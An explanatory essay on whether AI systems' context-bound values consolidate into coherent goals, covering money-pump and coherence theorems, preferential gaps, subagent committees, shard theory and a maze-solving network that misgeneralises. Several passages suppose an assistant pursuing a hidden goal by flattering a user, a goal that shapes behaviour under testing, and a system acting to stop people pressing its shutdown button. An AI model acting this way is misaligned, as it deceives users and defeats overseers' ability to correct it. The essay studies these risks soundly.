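# Whether capability and reflection unify context-bound AI values into coherent goals

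## What it means for an AI system's values to be a patchwork or to be unified

An AI system's values are the considerations that steer its choices, such as how frank to be, how much risk to accept, and whose wishes to follow. Training produces these values, and AI safety researchers disagree about how they fit together. Some expect a patchwork, a set of values that each influence decisions only in some situations, with no single goal behind them. Others expect the patchwork to give way to one goal or a few consistent ones (consolidation) as systems grow more capable or begin to examine their own values. Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, has described the alternatives as "a mishmash of contextually activated desires" and "ruthless coherent utility optimization".

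Whether an AI system's values are a patchwork or unified matters for safety. An unintended value in a patchwork causes trouble only in the situations that activate it, and developers who test those situations may find it. A single unintended goal would influence everything the system does, including how it behaves during testing.

Suppose an AI assistant receives three requests. A programmer asks it to make a failing test pass, and it fixes the faulty function instead of deleting the test. A woman asks whether she can stop taking her heart medicine, and it explains the danger of stopping suddenly and tells her to speak to her doctor first. A man shares a poem he has just written, plainly hoping for praise, and the assistant praises two lines and doesn't mention the rest.

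On the patchwork account, correctness explains the first reply, caution the second, and kindness the third. Each is a contextually activated value, a learned influence on decisions that features of the situation switch on. Kindness, for example, does not influence how the assistant repairs a function.

Now suppose the same assistant has a single goal, that people keep using it. Broken code would drive the programmer away, a medical disaster would ruin the assistant's reputation, and blunt criticism would hurt the poet. The assistant would therefore give the same three replies, word for word. A goal that isn't self-serving, such as each user's long-term welfare, would lead to much the same replies. The two accounts predict different replies only in some further situation. Suppose the poet writes back that he is leaving his job to live off his poems. In the patchwork, his message activates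 both caution and kindness, and the reply depends on which is stronger. An assistant whose goal is to keep him as a user would continue to praise his poems for as long as praise keeps him using it.

The values visible in records of real conversations look like a patchwork. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 308,210 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week of February 2025. They used a language model to list the values visible in each reply and found 3,307 in total. A few, such as "transparency", appeared in all sorts of conversations, but most belonged to particular tasks. For example, "healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. Three quarters of the values each occurred less than 0.04% of the time.

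This is weaker support than it seems. The researchers counted a value whenever some consideration appeared to influence a reply, and they made no claim about the model's internals. An assistant with one hidden goal would also talk about boundaries to people with troubled relationships. The count also depends on how finely the researchers divided the values, since they could sort all 3,307 into five broad groups.

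### How a language model gets its dispositions

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For text, the network predicts the next word or word-fragment, and the training process adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is poor. The result is a base model, which can continue a doctor's letter or a flatterer's and favours one over the other only when the preceding text suggests it.

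Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Scores for conversation often reflect the preferences of human raters, while scores for mathematics and code can come from automatic checks of whether the answer is right. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, also mentions a more recent stage called character training, in which developers shape a model's personality and values.

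A model is rewarded for correct code while coding and for pleasant replies while chatting, and a tendency that develops in one setting may stay there. That is the main reason to expect a patchwork from present methods. One reason to doubt it is that a reward function is an explicit objective, which a system trained towards high reward might adopt as its goal. Levine warns that this often does not happen, especially when the system works in conditions unlike those of its training. Quintin Pope, a guest on Filan's podcast AXRP, made a similar point about GPT-4, which was trained to minimise prediction error but does not have that as its goal. Pope is a proponent of shard theory, which holds that past reinforcement forms many context-bound values. He described reinforcement learning as a small addition to pretraining, but practice has since changed. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements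 now come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computing at the time of use.

That extra computing is used for what developers call reasoning. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, in which it can break a problem into parts, compare plans and abandon a bad start. The weights normally stay fixed during this process, so if a model found that two of its values conflict and settled on a rule for reconciling them, the rule would not carry over to the next conversation unless someone trained the model on it or the system saved it in a file that it reads later.

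### Four properties that go by the name of coherence

Much of the argument about consolidation depends on what "coherence" means, and people use the word for at least four properties. For example, critics read *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic researchers measured how consistently models fail, as a claim about whether advanced AI will pursue goals. In the discussion under one critical post, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a member of the research team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what the team had measured.

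A system's preferences are consistent when its choices fit together. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) includes the standard example of inconsistent preferences, in which someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. She will pay a little for each swap, so she can end up with the fruit she started with and less money. This is called a money pump. Coherence arguments generalise from such losses to the claim that an agent that avoids them all must behave as an expected utility maximiser, which means it acts as if it gave each outcome a number and chose the option with the highest probability-weighted average.

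A system can have this property and lack the others. For example, a travel assistant's choices might never contradict each other, even though it ranks hotels by price and restaurants by hygiene and plans nothing beyond the current booking. It might also break ties at random, so the same request can return different hotels on different days.

Choices can also be coherent in the sense that the system repeats them when someone repeats the question. *The Hot Mess of AI* deals with this property, and only for mistakes. The researchers split a model's error into two terms:

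error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a model's tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is its tendency to pick different options on different attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has an error-incoherence of zero. The team accepted in the online discussion that a broken model giving one fixed answer to everything also scores zero. A system could state the circular fruit preferences every time it was asked, so repeating the same answers does not guarantee that the preferences are consistent with each other.

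Whether a model's values look unified also depends on which questions count as the same. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) reviews several studies of which values models put first when two conflict. The models show structured priorities, but these shift with the method, for instance when researchers replace multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

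A third use of the word refers to one value operating in every context. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) comes close to this use when it suggests that a model's character, if it is more than superficial role-play, consists of stable values and preferences across situations and over time. A system could be polite in every reply but have no aim that lasts beyond the reply. Its judgement of what is polite may be noisy, so that it picks different phrasings on different days. It may also have circular preferences, rating a first draft above a second for warmth, the second above a third for tact, and the third above the first for brevity. Its politeness would decide little about the code or medical advice it gives. The unified picture needs a value that governs what the system does, and a value can be present in every context without doing that.

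The remaining property is pursuit of a long-range goal. Suppose an agent has a month to raise a shop's sales, and it makes plans, recovers from setbacks and keeps going to the end. It also spends money on switching suppliers, then spends more on switching back. If it is restarted from the same point, it may try to increase revenue instead of the number of items sold, which was its aim the first time. On its next job, cutting a hospital's costs, it has no interest left in sales.

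This kind of ability has grown quickly. One measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes about half the time. Levine notes that on a set of software tasks, it rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. Systems can evidently pursue a goal that a user gives them for much longer than before, but the time horizon does not measure whether they carry a goal of their own from one task to the next.

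A patchwork of values can be stable. Suppose the assistant receives each of the three opening requests a thousand times, and it always repairs the function, urges caution and praises the poem. It would still have no single goal. It might even pass every test of preference consistency, because an observer could write one ranking of outcomes that takes the situation into account: working code when the task is code, safety when health is at stake, and kindness when someone shows a poem. AI Impacts points out that any history of behaviour fits some utility function, namely one that rates exactly that history highest. Such a function only describes what the assistant has already done. It doesn't help predict what the assistant will do about a poet who quits his job, whereas a real goal would.

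### The two positions and the two proposed causes

People who expect AI values to remain a patchwork start from the minds we know. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that no human or other animal pursues a single goal with strong coherence, that deep learning seems unlikely to produce a system that does, and that such coherence may even be contrary to the nature of general intelligence. On this view, a system can become more competent while its values remain numerous and tied to particular contexts. One commenter on the Anthropic paper observed that an infant is easier to describe in terms of a few aims than the adult it becomes, because the infant can do only a few things, most of which serve to get it food and sleep. Another pointed out that making one's values consistent takes effort that could go into acting on them. A very capable system might lose little by leaving its values inconsistent.

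Those who expect consolidation reply that conflicting values waste effort. AI Impacts compares an agent with such values to a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities and spends much of its energy undoing its own work. An agent that sometimes pushes for a thing and sometimes against it changes the world less than one that pushes consistently in one direction. Developers are also working hard to build systems that can complete long projects, which is difficult for a system with conflicting values. *Value systematization*, by Richard Ngo, adds that values may also become unified without the pressure of such losses, if an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The position is a claim about the direction of pressure, so it does not require present models to be unified. AI Impacts accepts that the pressure exists but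 says it may often be too weak to matter.

The case for consolidation relies on two different causes, capability and reflection. Capability is how well a system performs tasks. It could unify a system's values without the system considering those values, if training steadily penalised agents that undo their own work, or if competition removed such agents. In reflection, an agent examines and possibly revises its own values. According to AI Impacts, an agent can repair its own inconsistencies only if it can detect them, the likely loss is large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of that loss motivates it to change, and it is able to alter its preferences. Greater capability helps with detection but does much less to let an agent alter its preferences, because a model that proves difficult theorems in a chat window may have no means of changing its weights or instructions. A much weaker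 agent that keeps and edits a file of its own rules does have such means, at least for whatever the file controls. Developers can also make the repair themselves, in which case the outcome depends on what they want.

### Three kinds of successor

Claims about what "more capable systems" will do also depend on how a later system descends from an earlier one. A successor (a more capable system that follows a present one) can arise in three ways.

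Developers can give the same model more resources, such as longer reasoning, better tools or a larger memory. Bengio and colleagues cite a model whose results on mathematics and science questions improved substantially when researchers let it compute for longer. The weights stay the same, and so do any values training left in them, though longer reasoning may lead the model to apply several of those values to one decision.

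Developers can also keep fine-tuning the same model, which updates it without repeating pretraining. Its abilities accumulate from round to round. Each round starts from the model's existing values and may strengthen, weaken or merge them.

Developers can instead train a new model from scratch, which takes weeks or months of pretraining on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The new model's weights do not come directly from the old one's. The two may still resemble each other, because the company will probably reuse much of its data and methods, and may train the new model partly on text the old one wrote. Outsiders often cannot tell which approach a developer used for a particular release, since most developers publish little about how they build their most advanced models.

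## The money pump, and agents that escape it without a single goal

The money pump is the main theoretical reason to expect capability to unify an AI system's values. Suppose an agent owns item A and 100 coins. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it will pay one coin for any swap it prefers. A trader offers it C for A and a coin, then B for C and a coin, then A for B and a coin, and it accepts each time. It now owns A again and has 97 coins. After 33 rounds it has A and one coin, and it spends that coin to swap A for C.

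Any ranking without a cycle would stop the loss. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2019) points out that three pizza toppings have at least six consistent orderings. The money pump therefore gives the agent a reason to have a consistent ranking, but no reason to choose one over another.

The loop also works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers and that the trader will leave if it refuses one. If it held B, it would pay to swap it for A. Trading C for B would therefore leave it with A and 97 coins, and it would rather keep C and 99 coins. So it accepts C, refuses B, and has paid one coin for something it prefers to A.

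According to Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), philosophers who defend money-pump arguments want to go beyond the simple loop and show that an agent with faulty preferences will accept a losing series of trades even when it knows every offer in advance. If the agent loses only because it didn't see the offers coming, the fault may lie in its ignorance rather than its preferences.

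### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

Avoiding circles is a long way from maximising expected utility. To cover the distance, writers on AI often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, so a guaranteed outcome counts as one too. A mixture of two lotteries gives the agent one of them with some probability between 0 and 1, and the other otherwise. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, translated the theorem into a form that a computer can check step by step, using the four traditional axioms:

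- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it finds p at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then it finds p at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if it prefers p to q and q to r, then it prefers some mixture of p and r to q, and prefers q to some other mixture of p and r.
- Independence: if it prefers p to q, then it prefers a mixture of p with r to the same mixture of q with r.

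An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers p to q exactly when p has the higher expected utility:

EU(p) = p(x₁)·u(x₁) + p(x₂)·u(x₂) + …

The utilities come from the agent's choices between gambles. The best outcome, A, is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0. If the agent finds B exactly as good as a 60% chance of A with C otherwise, B has a utility of 0.6. An even chance of B or C then has an expected utility of 0.3, so the agent must rank it below a 40% chance of A with C otherwise.

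This describes an agent whose preferences already obey the axioms. The theorem doesn't prove that any agent's preferences obey them, or that they will come to do so as the agent gets more capable. It involves no trader and no loss. Li calls completeness an idealisation, since people sometimes find options hard to compare, and notes that experiments have challenged independence.

Thornley reviewed the other results that AI safety writers call coherence theorems and found none that would close this gap. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that do worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start. One reader, commenting on *There are no coherence theorems*, called the title "straightforwardly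 wrong". Much of that dispute is about what counts as a coherence theorem. In a looser sense, the term covers any result of the form "if you avoid this sort of self-inflicted loss, we can describe you as having this sort of consistency", and results of that form exist. Whether a money-pump argument can support each of the four axioms is a separate question.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson set out to supply such arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Thornley sees two limits to what the book implies about AI. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the axioms, not that advanced systems will satisfy them. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they don't support those axioms if completeness fails.

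The case for continuity is further weakened because an agent can violate continuity without a guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but dreads C so much that it would take B over any gamble that includes C. It will pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten risk of C, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be unwise, but each penny reduces its risk of C.

### A trader who meets the agent at work and at home

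An agent with context-bound values seems vulnerable to its own kind of money pump. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y at work and Y to X at home, and in either place will pay a coin to get the one it prefers. Each morning at the office, a trader gives it X in exchange for Y and a coin. Each evening at its house, he gives it Y in exchange for X and a coin. The agent loses 2 coins a day, so its 100 coins last 50 days.

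The trader must know both preferences and which surroundings activate each. He must also be able to reach the agent in both places, because if he can only get into the office, he earns a single coin. The agent must have no cheaper way of getting what it wants, and it must either miss the pattern or notice it and keep paying. The trader's task is easier if he controls the surroundings. This could make language models more vulnerable than people, because they infer their situation largely from text, which a user can write.

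Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on what X and Y are. Suppose X is a pair of smart shoes and Y a pair of slippers. Wearing shoes at work is a different outcome from wearing them at home, and the same goes for slippers, so there are four outcomes. If shoes at work and slippers at home each have a utility of 1, and the other two outcomes have a utility of 0, the inconsistency disappears. The agent is an expected utility maximiser that pays for two useful things a day, much as a commuter buys two train tickets. It could save money by leaving the shoes at the office and the slippers at home, but its failure to think of that is poor planning, not a conflict in its preferences.

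Suppose X and Y are two versions of a price list that takes effect on Friday, and only the version in place then affects anyone. From Monday to Thursday, the agent pays every morning at work to make X the current version and every evening at home to change it back to Y. An observer can still interpret the agent as consistent by treating "X, chosen at work" and "X, chosen at home" as different outcomes, but then the agent must care about where it was when it chose, apart from anything the choice brings about. If it cares only about Friday's prices, it is wasting its money.

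An AI system could suffer the second kind of loss without any trader. Suppose two sessions of one model can both change a setting in a company's software. One session helps engineers, and its active value is reliability, so it lowers the setting. The other answers customers' complaints, and its active value is helpfulness, so it raises the setting again. If this continues, the company keeps paying for computing time and never gets a stable product.

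### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

If X at work and X at home can be different outcomes, so can X on a Tuesday and X on a Wednesday, or X after a refusal and X after a sale. Taken far enough, this makes every complete history of events its own outcome. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, based an objection to coherence arguments on this possibility in 2018. As Ronny Fernandez (2019) summarises it in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't imply that a system is goal-directed.

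For the agent with 100 coins, such a function assigns 1 to the history in which the agent completes the cycle of trades 33 times and spends its last coin on C, and 0 to every other history. By this standard, the agent did as well as it could, and stopping the trader would have harmed the agent.

Shah's objection blocks the step from "advanced systems will be coherent" to "advanced systems will pursue long-range goals". It also weakens the money pump itself, because an agent that values whole histories in this way never loses anything by its own standards. A money pump only hurts an agent that cares about something the pump takes away, such as the coins it has left at the end. Predicting behaviour from coherence therefore requires a separate reason to think that advanced systems will care about such outcomes.

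Training may supply the reason. Suppose developers score a trading agent by its balance at the end of each month. Trading in circles lowers the score, so training weakens the tendency to do it, and a strange preference for histories full of circular trades would not last long. This is a good reply to Shah where it applies, but it depends on how developers score the system and very little on the theorem. If raters instead score an assistant's replies one at a time, circular choices across several conversations never affect the score.

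A different reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. For example, one might require that if an agent prefers an hour in one state to an hour in another, it also prefers ten hours in the first state to ten hours in the second. A function that singles out one peculiar history would fail this test, and circling would again count as a loss. But sensible values often depend on history. People care whether someone gained their money by theft, and developers want a system's preferences to depend on whether it deceived anyone to reach a good result. A restriction strict enough to make the coherence argument work could exclude these values too.

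One can also ask how much a utility function explains. "Win the game" helps predict a chess program's moves in positions nobody has seen before, while the function that fits a twitching robot only records its twitches. On this approach, goal-directedness has to be established from evidence about a particular system. Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between expected utility and goals. Katja Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, claiming that coherence arguments imply a force that pushes agents towards consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

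### Preferences with gaps

An agent can also break the axioms by having too few preferences. It has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither and isn't indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes a gap from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But if they can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, they probably still can't choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

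No utility function can represent such preferences. It would have to assign the same number to the egg and the album, and the same number to the album and the egg with the dollar. The egg would then have the same value with or without the dollar, but the owner would prefer to have the dollar. A patchwork of values could easily have gaps like this. An assistant's training may have taught it to rank repairs to a function and to rank replies to a poet, but not how to weigh kindness to the poet against a cleaner repair.

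Suppose an agent has three options: A, a slightly worse version A−, and B. It prefers A to A− and has a gap between B and each of the others. The agent starts with A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and the agent may accept because it prefers neither. The trader then offers A− for B, and the agent may accept for the same reason. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A, and this can happen even if it knew about both offers from the start. Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

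Unlike the circular agent, this one can refuse either swap without giving up anything it prefers. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already passed up. After trading A for B, the agent keeps B when the trader offers A−, because A− is worse than A.

The policy does not force an agent that plans ahead to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent gives up A for a choice between B and D. The policy causes trouble only if it rules out B, because B is worse than A, and leaves D, which the agent likes even less than B. But then D is also worse than A, by transitivity, so an agent that saw this choice coming would have kept A. Thornley concludes that an agent with gaps can protect itself against every money pump for completeness and keep all its gaps.

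The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can reason backwards from them. The policy also requires the agent to remember which options it has passed up, which a language model may be unable to do. A model could trade A for B in one conversation and then, with no record of that trade, B for A− in another. It would follow the policy in both conversations, and the owner would still end up with A−.

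Sami Petersen (2023) formally proved a broader result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. His rule for choosing between whole plans, Dynamic Strong Maximality, lets the agent pick any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent that applies this rule while reasoning backwards is invulnerable, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. He also shows that reasoning backwards with an ordinary rule for eliminating worse options doesn't guarantee invulnerability.

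An agent that follows Petersen's rule might still drift towards complete preferences, because each arbitrary choice limits what it can do later. Petersen calls this trammelling. He proves that it doesn't occur if no new options appear, and that it has a fixed limit if unforeseen options do. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

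A commenter replied that Petersen has moved the completion of preferences to the start, because the agent picks a plan at the beginning and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. The objection is serious for Thornley's aim of designing an AI system that doesn't resist when people shut it down. If such a system picks a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it may act to keep people from pressing it. Petersen answered that what matters is which plans the agent would have accepted beforehand. This answer seems sufficient for the question of consolidation, because a system can commit itself to a plan for one task, finish it, and approach the next task with the same gaps in its preferences as before.

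Uncertainty can also restrict an agent with gaps. Suppose a red box contains a dollar, plus the egg if a fair coin lands heads or the album if it lands tails. A blue box contains the album on heads and the egg on tails. However the coin lands, the agent has a gap between the contents of the two boxes. Yet the red box offers the same chances of the egg or the album as the blue box, plus a dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the red box. If they are right, rationality requires more of an agent with gaps than comparing the boxes separately for heads and tails would suggest, but the agent can keep its gap between the egg and the album.

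### Committees, and committees that sign contracts

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) describes an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members each have a veto. In his example, one member cares only whether a pizza has pepperoni, and the other only whether it has mushrooms. The committee accepts a change if it leaves neither member worse off, so it will move from plain cheese to pepperoni and from pepperoni to a pizza with both. It won't move between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction, because one member would lose. It therefore never pays for a series of trades that brings it back to where it started. Wentworth shows that such a committee, with enough members, can represent any preferences that don't contain cycles.

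Committees can also model preferences that depend on the past. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two states, one for each route. She can't move directly between them, so she has no preference between them, which is another gap. He thinks financial markets work this way, because the distribution of wealth among traders depends on past trades and affects what the market does next. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he said that coherence theorems tacitly assume preferences don't depend on the path. Without that assumption, a system can be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function. His claim about markets may be less secure than he suggests, because two readers who searched the literature found no general proof that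 markets lack a utility function.

Wentworth later changed his mind. Nate Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, reconstructs the conversations behind the change, and Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, turn Soares's objection into an argument. They imagine that John and David share a pizza and will change it only if neither objects. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. John ranks anchovy below both, and David ranks it above both:

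| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Each veto protects the person who makes it, but together they block a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would suit both of them.

So they sign a contract. Suppose they get one offer an evening for 100 evenings, and would be offered anchovy ten times while they have mushroom and pepperoni twenty times while they have anchovy. John gives up his veto over the move from mushroom to anchovy. A coin toss at the signing decides whether David gives up his veto over the move from anchovy to pepperoni, so on average ten of those twenty offers go through. The pair can expect ten fewer evenings of mushroom, ten more of pepperoni, and the same number of anchovy. On average, John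 loses 10 units of utility from the moves to anchovy and gains 20 from the moves to pepperoni, while David gains 20 and loses 10, so each is better off by 10.

This has the same structure as A, A− and B, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as A− and anchovy as B. Wentworth and Lorell claim that an agent whose preferences contain such a trio can always do better by its original preferences if it fills the gaps, randomly if necessary. An agent without such a trio already behaves like a utility maximiser. They conclude that agents with gaps have an incentive to complete their preferences, so the committee would be temporary.

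Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and they list several weaknesses. The argument assumes that John and David have the same expectations about future offers. It also has them look ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that this makes sense if something outside the pair sets the preferences in advance, such as a designer or the training process that adjusts a network. Contracts can also fail for ordinary reasons. If two castaways know that the only rescue boat has room for one, neither has much reason to sign away his place.

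Thornley, in a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, traced the committee's loss to its decision rule, under which a member vetoes any swap that looks worse to him at that moment, even if a better one will follow. Under Thornley's alternative, the Caprice Rule, the agent rules out any series of trades that ends in something worse than another available series would, then chooses freely among the rest. An agent that knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni will end with either anchovy or pepperoni, not mushroom, so it gets the benefit of the contract while keeping the gaps in its preferences.

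That leaves an agent that can't see the later trades. It may end up with A when it could have had something better, A+, but it won't know this, so it has no reason to change. For Thornley this breaks the traditional argument, on which agents notice their losses and reform. A designer who can see further than the agent might fill the gaps on its behalf, but he needs some idea of which trades the agent will face. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B, and there is an even chance that choosing B would have led to A+ and that choosing A would have led to B+. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses the better item with a probability of

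0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. Making the agent always choose A or always choose B doesn't help. If the chances are 0.6 and 0.4 instead, always choosing B reduces the probability of a miss to 0.4, but an agent that can look ahead could reduce it to zero.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore works best for systems that others optimise. Present language models fit that description fairly well, and Thornley grants that training may make complete preferences hard to avoid. But training fills only the gaps in a model's preferences that affect its score.

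### From a reason to change to a change

An agent with circular preferences has a reason to change them if it cares about its money. Whether it will change them depends partly on its surroundings, because a money pump needs someone to run it. That trader must discover the circular preferences, have access to the agent, and make more from the trades than they cost. The trader must also go unnoticed, because developers who find a system paying for the same thing repeatedly will probably require a person to approve payments, which would stop the loss without changing the preferences. Losses that involve no trader, like the software setting that two sessions keep changing, may put more pressure on developers because they recur every day and everyone involved wants them to stop.

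Adam Bales's *Will AI avoid exploitation?* rejects the argument that AI will maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. According to Riley Harris's summary, Bales denies that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that knowing an agent maximises expected utility would let us predict its behaviour. The usual reason to expect AI to avoid exploitation is that developers put enormous effort into making systems competent and discard those that perform badly. This does select for good performance, but a system that is exploitable in principle and never meets an exploiter performs just as well as a consistent one.

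Training on long tasks probably creates the strongest pressure toward coherence, because an agent that undoes its own work gets a lower score. The agent might respond by acquiring consistent preferences, or it might learn to stop after changing the same file three times. That habit improves the score about as much on tasks like those in training, but it leaves the conflicting values in place. They would cause problems again in a new kind of task where the waste takes a different form.

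A language model that notices its losses usually can't bind itself in advance as John and David do, because its weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Even an agent that can revise its preferences has no obvious reason to make them more consistent. Suppose a woman is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. She will trade two dollars for an apple and then the apple for one dollar, which loses her a dollar. She would stop losing money if she settled on one price for apples, and she would stop minding the loss if she no longer cared about money. Her present preferences don't clearly favour either change, because she finds each trade acceptable but dislikes the result. People seem to become more consistent when someone points out a circle in their preferences, but an AI system might react differently.

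The agent with the price list could also stop its losses without acquiring a single goal. It could adopt the rule that the first version it chooses each week stands until Friday. It would still prefer X at work and Y at home, and Friday's outcome would depend on where it was when it first thought about prices that week.

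## Shard theory and a maze-solving network with two goals

The agent with the price list had different preferences at work and at home only because the example required it. Shard theory is an account of how a learning system could come to have such preferences. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set it out in 2022 as a theory of human values. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Pope was a PhD student at Oregon State University when Filan (2023) interviewed him. In CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), past rewards form a person's contextually activated values, which Pope and Turner call shards. *Shard Theory*, an overview of the wider research programme, also applies the idea to artificial systems that learn by reinforcement.

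### How reinforcement builds a shard

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that learns to like juice. They assume that the baby starts with almost no learned behaviour, learns to predict its surroundings, and has a few inborn reactions, such as the response to the taste of sugar, that work as rewards. The baby waves its arms about, and by luck a hand closes on a pouch of juice and brings it to the baby's mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever computation led up to it, a step called credit assignment. Here the computation is something like "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it".

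The next time a pouch is in front of the baby, the baby is more likely to grab it, and another taste of sugar strengthens the habit. One day the pouch is behind the baby, who happens to turn round and find it, so the reward also strengthens turning round. As the baby gets better at predicting its surroundings, it no longer needs to see the pouch and will go to the kitchen if it knows there is juice there. By this stage the baby wants juice, a thing in its picture of the world, and has no separate aim of getting as much reward as possible.

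*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* makes the same point about AI. Reinforcement learning agents carry out the computations that training strengthened and do not, by default, try to maximise reward.

This process ties each value to a context because a reward strengthens only the computations that were running at the time. If the baby has only drunk juice in the kitchen, nothing has strengthened juice-seeking in the bath. In CHAI's social example, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. This forms a friendship shard that is active around friends. The order of events also matters, because a child who first finds juice in the fridge may always look there and never discover the bottles in the cupboard. Two children with the same inborn rewards can therefore grow up with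 different habits and values.

A situation often activates more than one shard. For example, a toddler might see a pouch of juice just as a favourite aunt walks in. Shard theorists say the juice shard and the aunt shard "bid" for plans, meaning that each makes certain plans more likely by whatever means earned reward in the past. The juice shard might call up a memory of the taste, which makes the child more likely to reach for the pouch. The child may reach for it, turn to the aunt, and then reach for it again. Shard theorists have not specified how strong each bid is or how the bids combine into one action, and they have no agreed way to identify the shards in a given system.

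Shards are also cruder than the members of Wentworth's committee, who each ranked every pizza and could foresee the effects of a contract. Most shards do no planning, and one might only trigger a grab. They all share the same world model.

### A network trained to find cheese

When Pope and Turner published the theory, nobody had confirmed that trained networks develop several situation-bound goals. Turner then supervised a project that looked for them in a network small enough to study closely. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find a piece of cheese in a maze. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and moves one square or stays where it is.

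The network trained on 100,000 mazes for a total of 200 million steps. It earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ended the run. It always started at the bottom left, and the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Until the last few steps, heading for the cheese therefore also meant heading for the corner, and the reward strengthened both tendencies.

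The researchers then placed the cheese anywhere in the maze. The mazes have no loops, so there is a single shortest route to the cheese and another to the corner. Mini and colleagues call the point where these routes split the decision square. They ran the network in 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and cheese outside the block used in training. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the other 28.6%, some runs went towards the corner and others ended at neither place.

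Three distances did a fairly good job of predicting whether the network would reach the cheese. The researchers combined them in a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ − b₁·D₁ − b₂·D₂ − b₃·D₃

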